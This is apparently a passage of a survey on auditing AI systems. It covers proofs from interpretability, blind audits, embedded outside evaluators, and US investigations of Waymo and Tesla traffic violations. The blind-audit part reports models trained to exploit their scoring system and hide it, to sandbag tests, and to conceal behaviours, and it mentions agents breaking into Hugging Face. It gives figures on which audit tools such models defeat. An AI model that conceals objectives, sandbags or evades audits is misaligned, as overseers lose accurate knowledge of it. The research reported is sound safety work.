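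The tools in this test could only read activations, so the results are not evidence against interventions that alter them. The results do suggest that an auditor who can change the input should do that before relying on a description of the model's internal state.

### Turning a mechanism into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) went further in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* and used an explanation of how a network works to prove how accurate it is. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A transformer uses an operation called attention, which sets how much each part of the input contributes to the output.

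The networks give more attention to larger numbers and then copy whichever number received the most. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 therefore gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53 percent, of the attention, slightly more than the three 49s combined.

There are 16.8 million possible lists. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use the mechanism to different degrees, including these three:

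| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Run it only on lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | At least 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers together | 2 million | At least 70.2% |

The middle strategy works because these networks combine their parts in such a way that a network that is right on certain simpler lists made from the same numbers must also be right on the full list. The strategy that needs the least computation also relies on attention growing steadily with the size of the number.

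The proofs that need less compute are weaker because no explanation covers every detail of the weights. A proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. The unexplained parts were small in practice, but their worst cases multiplied from one step to the next, and some strategies proved only that the accuracy was above 0.0003 percent. Gross and colleagues expect the same difficulty in larger networks and leave those to future work.

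The calculation uses the network's own weights, so a mistaken explanation only lowers the accuracy that can be proved. It cannot produce a false guarantee, as it could with a surrogate tree. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes the method as a way to judge explanations. The guarantee is an average over all lists, so it can put an upper bound on how often a network breaks a rule but cannot identify the cases where it does. In this example, running the network on every list was also feasible and gave a better answer.

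### Blind audits

Large language models have billions of weights, so auditors usually look for particular behaviors rather than try to explain the whole network. Researchers test these audits by planting a behavior in a model and asking people who do not know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Three of four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). The team that failed was the only one without the model's weights and training data.

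A later exercise at the UK AI Security Institute went worse for the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had to identify which of five models were hiding some of their abilities during tests. It classified one model correctly after 160 hours, and two after another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Probes gave some correct warnings, but they also gave false alarms because the opposing team had given harmless models odd habits.

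Exercises with people are hard to repeat, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring one country's interests, and not to admit it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

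| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with many automatically written openings | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four points on the models trained most strongly not to confess. They did help in some cases. For example, sparse autoencoders raised detection of one model's bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, although two of the output-based tools reached 15. Sometimes a tool produced the right clue but the investigator ignored or misread it, so a stronger investigator might get more from the same tools.

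An audit that finds no hidden behavior provides limited reassurance. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behavior and that the auditor can recognize a correct guess. If the audit finds 58 percent of such behaviors, a model that passes still has a 4.5 percent chance of having one. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2 percent. At that rate, the chance would be 8 percent. Behaviors that arise naturally in training could be harder to find than planted ones.

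An auditor with a written rule has an easier task than these investigators because the rule supplies the hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one. An auditor with a company's refund policy, for example, knows to look for improper refunds, but the policy doesn't help the auditor find harmful behavior that its writers never imagined.

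### What access each method needs

| Method | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Editing inputs | Outputs |
| Surrogate tree | Outputs for chosen situations and, for VIPER, a score or probability for each action |
| Gradient attribution map | Weights, or a service that computes gradients |
| Probe | Activations and labeled examples |
| Intervention inside the network | Ability to change activations while the model runs |
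| Proof from a mechanism | Weights |
| Search for hidden behavior | Outputs at least, ideally also weights and training data |
| Check on how the developer trained and tested the model | Internal records and staff |

Even methods that use only a model's outputs can require more access than a public chat service provides. For example, an auditor who writes the beginning of the model's reply needs to control the exact text the model receives.

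Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a rigorous audit needs more than a model's outputs. With the weights, an auditor can search more effectively for inputs that cause failures, study the model's internal workings, and train it further to reveal abilities it doesn't normally show. Documents, data and the developer's own test results help the auditor choose what to test. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, since readers need to know this to interpret a clean result.

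*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats output access as the necessary minimum and argues that outputs are direct evidence of how a system behaves, that the same tests work on any kind of model, and that developers take less risk in sharing outputs. The blind audits give some support to both output access and deeper access. Output-based tools did best in *AuditBench*, but the most effective technique that Taylor and colleagues tried was training the suspect models on a correct example. The case for deeper access is currently stronger for letting auditors train the model and see development records than for giving them tools that describe activations.

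### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators had some deeper access before autumn 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit evaluator METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. However, METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol before it could be published.

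Access to a finished model also comes too late for some purposes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final versions could not have caught the behavior behind the break-in, because that behavior arose much earlier in development.

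*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them openly. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

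On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own training or controls, and may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the scheme falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September.

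Neither scheme follows an established standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

Redactions have already limited what outsiders can check. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, by METR's account, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A UK parliamentary committee then asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4. He declined to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard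 for others to verify METR's work".

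## Evidence from deployment: robotaxis and driver assistance under traffic law

People can film a company's cars on public roads, even if the company limits what outside evaluators publish about its models. In the United States, such evidence matters more for driving software than for avionics or medical devices, because carmakers certify their own vehicles and no federal agency approves the software before it goes on the road. Once the software is in use, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can open a preliminary evaluation of a suspected defect, demand records from the manufacturer and press for a recall, which for software usually means an update. If the agency doubts that a recall solved the problem, it can open a recall query.

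### The Atlanta video and the Austin cameras

On September 22, 2025, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came out of a side street in Atlanta toward the right side of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past its entire left side. A media report led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) noted that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had likely happened before.

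The school district in Austin, Texas, put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 and used them to catch drivers who passed illegally, according to School Transportation News. In a letter of November 20, the district reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the cases came after November 5, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. But Waymo installed the update gradually between November 5 and November 17, so some of those five cars may still have had the old software.

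On November 24, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix, would file a recall, and would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A week later, after the update was complete, a Waymo passed another Austin bus while students were boarding. The bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's statement in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. Waymo declined to suspend service, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do.

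### Why the cars moved off early

Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10 and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that most cars received in mid-September changed how they predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

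Waymo has not published the code, but in outline the update changed the order of priorities:

```
before:  IF blocking_priority_vehicle THEN move on
after:   IF bus_signal_on THEN stay stopped
         ELSE IF blocking_priority_vehicle THEN move on
```

The formula for the Texas school bus rule would count each of these early departures as a violation.

The faulty priority existed before the violations began. Waymo attributes the violations to the new prediction method, so tests of the priority feature with the previous software might have revealed no fault. The new method might also have passed a test of its overall accuracy in predicting other vehicles. Only a test of the whole system at a stopped school bus would have shown the conflict. Waymo needed no federal approval to release the change, whereas a medical device maker would have had to file a new submission for a significant change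 or follow a plan approved in advance.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating why its cars were passing school buses at a higher rate. The company linked 12 citations to this behavior, all between September 25 and November 14, and knew of no collisions. Austin alone had documented 19 incidents by November 20, though some may not have led to a citation and some may have had a different cause.

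### A wrong answer from a remote worker

An incident on January 12, 2026, had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a bus picking up students on an Austin street. The street had a left-turn lane but no divider, so the Texas rule required traffic in both directions to stop.

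A Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the worker answered "No". The Waymo then drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, one of which was a Waymo.

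The car had stopped correctly and sent the right query, but it moved off after a person told it that the signals were inactive. The change of priorities in the recall would therefore not have prevented this violation, yet a simple count of incidents after the update would still include it. The month before, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance and requested the criteria that the car or the remote worker uses to decide whether the car may pass a stopped bus.

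### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says the agency's main finding so far is that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The report also mentions six violations that Atlanta's public schools recorded.

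NHTSA has kept its total count of Waymo school bus incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Austin reported 14 incidents from before Waymo's letter of November 5, 2025. If NHTSA's count includes all 14, and most of the incidents it counted came after the November 17 software update, then at least 15 came after the update.

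Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received "no citations since March". Both statements can be true, since the later incidents could all have happened between November and March. If Waymo's statement is correct, it is fairly strong evidence of improvement. The 12 citations in the recall report came at a rate of about 1.6 a week. At that rate, Waymo would have received more than 30 citations over the roughly 20 weeks of school between April and early November 2026.

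This comparison assumes that the cars met as many stopped buses as before and that cameras and police monitored them as closely. It also doesn't show which software change caused any improvement. Violations don't always lead to citations. The first known case of the recalled behavior led to none, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the update inadequate, though the agency could later demand a new or wider recall.

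### How much of Waymo's system is learned

Waymo's researchers have published neural networks that predict the movements of other road users, so the new prediction method may well have been a learned model. The recall report does not specify whether it was. It attributes the violations to the combination of that method and a priority that Waymo had designed. The same conflict could have occurred in a system made entirely of explicit code. The method and the priority each make sense alone, so an inspector who reviewed them separately might have missed the problem.

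The school bus case therefore does not establish that learning caused the violations, but it does show that an auditor has to examine how the learned parts, the hand-written parts and the people who advise the car work together.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Two Tesla cases come closer to a contrast between explicit decision logic and a learned policy. Both concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. The driver remains responsible for obeying the law.

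In January 2022, Tesla filed a recall of 53,822 vehicles to remove a "rolling stop" function from a test version of FSD. Its recall report gave the conditions under which a car could go through an all-way stop without stopping:

```
IF   the driver has enabled the function
AND  the car is approaching an all-way stop below 5.6 mph
AND  it detects no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby
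AND  visibility is sufficient
AND  every road entering the intersection has a limit of 30 mph or less
THEN continue at up to 5.6 mph
```

An inspector could establish that this function broke the law by reading its conditions, without a video or a crash. Tesla reported no crashes linked to the function. The remedy was also easy to specify, since Tesla only had to disable the function. However, the car relied on its vision system to decide whether a pedestrian was nearby, so an inspector who read the rule still could not see how the car evaluated that condition.

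### Red lights and wrong-way driving

NHTSA opened a much larger investigation of FSD on October 7, 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. The table shows the violations alleged in the reports, and its rows overlap because some reports allege more than one kind.

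| Alleged violation | Owner complaints | Media reports | Crash reports from the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or failing to stay stopped at a red light | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The case began as a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of an NHTSA investigation. NHTSA told Tesla in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that by December 3 it had 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 crash reports that might be relevant. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal referred to NHTSA's investigations of Tesla as ongoing but did not give the status of this one.

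Tesla's release notes for version 12 of FSD, which reached customers in early 2024, described its city driving software as a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips. The network replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. If a car driven by such a network runs a red light, engineers have no condition like the rolling-stop rule to delete. They can retrain the network or add a separate check, and then they have to gather evidence that the change worked. The investigation also covers earlier versions of FSD, and NHTSA's public counts do not list them separately, so the counts can't show whether end-to-end learning made violations more or less common.

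Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. This suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable, which would let investigators study it under controlled conditions. The agency understood that Tesla had since taken action to address the problem there. Without knowing what Tesla changed, an outsider can't tell whether the remedy would help at other intersections.

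Human supervision also complicates the evidence. A driver who brakes before a red light may prevent a violation the software was about to commit, and may never report it. When a violation is alleged, NHTSA has to confirm that FSD was controlling the car at the time. It is also investigating whether drivers had enough warning to intervene.

### What NHTSA asks for

NHTSA's letters to the two companies resemble an audit plan. Waymo had to state how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. For each incident, the agency wanted video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it. It also wanted a reconstruction that included the car's planned path and where it predicted other road users would go. Waymo had to explain each decision briefly and supply further views if the behavior was still unclear.

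NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD engaged and for the software version in each incident. For crashes, it also asked whether the system had perceived the signals and signs correctly and what it had planned to do. A company that does not answer fully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The number of incidents depends on how an incident is defined. NHTSA's letter to Waymo includes passing a bus that is only starting to extend its stop arm, while the Texas rule depends on whether the bus's visual signal is operating. Some records also count citations, while others count incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's summary of the recall query lists eight citations from Austin, whereas the district told CBS News in December 2025 that it knew of 20 incidents (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

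### Missing denominators

The number of times a rule applied to deployed cars is rarely public. In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer told a television station that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). If the cars had 3,000 encounters a week in the autumn of 2025, they would have had about 22,000 over the roughly seven weeks in which Waymo received its 12 citations, or about one citation for every 1,800 encounters.

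But the statement does not define "encounter". If only one bus in ten was stopped with its signal on, the rate would be one in 180. If cameras and police also caught only half of the violations, it would be one in 90. The public figures are consistent with all three rates.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve automated driving but, as the two senators complain, not miles driven, fleet size or traffic violations that cause no crash. None of the school bus violations in Waymo's recall caused a collision, so the crash reports could have omitted all of them. NHTSA describes the reports as an early warning of defects, not as a basis for comparing companies.

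### Comparison with human drivers

Human drivers also break the school bus rule, as the drivers of the other five vehicles did in the January incident. One incident cannot show which group breaks it more often. Suppose human drivers in a city meet a stopped bus 100,000 times and pass it illegally 1,000 times, while robotaxis meet one 400 times and pass it illegally 12 times. Human drivers would account for 99 percent of the violations, but the robotaxis' rate per encounter would be three times as high.

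Austin's cameras could support a fair comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers, because they record both at the same buses and in the same traffic. To calculate rates, the district would also have to count the vehicles that stopped. Waymo's safety board reviewed rates of illegal passing by human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not give those rates. Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, but that figure would not change if a car illegally passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

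Crash comparisons can mislead even when the mileage is known. The senators, drawing on a Reuters investigation, criticize Tesla for comparing crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with a broader federal category of crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Tesla also compares its cars with a US fleet that is much older on average. It attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within five seconds before the crash, while NHTSA's reporting window is 30 seconds. If a driver took control eight seconds before a crash to escape a bad maneuver, NHTSA's rules would require a report, but Tesla's safety statistics would not count it as an FSD crash.

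### Checking whether an update worked

Waymo could test an update like the school bus fix in ways that outsiders cannot. It could replay recorded encounters with the new software in a simulator, though other road users might have reacted differently to a car that stayed stopped. It could also compare cars running the old and new versions during the 12 days when both were on the road.

The amount of evidence Waymo would need to show that an update worked depends on how often the old software broke the rule. If it did so in one of every 200 encounters with a stopped bus, then by the rule of three Waymo would need about 6,000 encounters without a violation to show that the new version is at least ten times better. This would take two weeks at 3,000 encounters a week, and 20 weeks at 300. An outsider who sees only citations cannot do this calculation. The best check would match Waymo's logs with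 footage from the buses.

A later problem shows that a violation can recur after an update. In June 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven into freeway construction zones. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. A later version of the report says Waymo began updating its cars on June 16 and returning them to freeways on June 25. Between October 1 and November 9, its cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or an injury.

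The June update may have failed, or it may have solved the problem it addressed and left others. Determining which would require both the number of incidents and the number of closed lanes the cars handled correctly, before and after the update. California regulators barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways without waiting for such an analysis, citing an imminent hazard to workers. Waymo soon withdrew from freeways nationwide.

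In November, Waymo issued a new recall for the closed lanes and another for cars that did not stay stopped when police signaled them by hand. Each covered 4,488 vehicles. The remedy for the closed lanes, for now, is to keep the cars off freeways, which narrows their operational design domain. Outsiders can check this much more easily than a change to the driving software, because a single driverless Waymo on a freeway would show that the restriction had failed.
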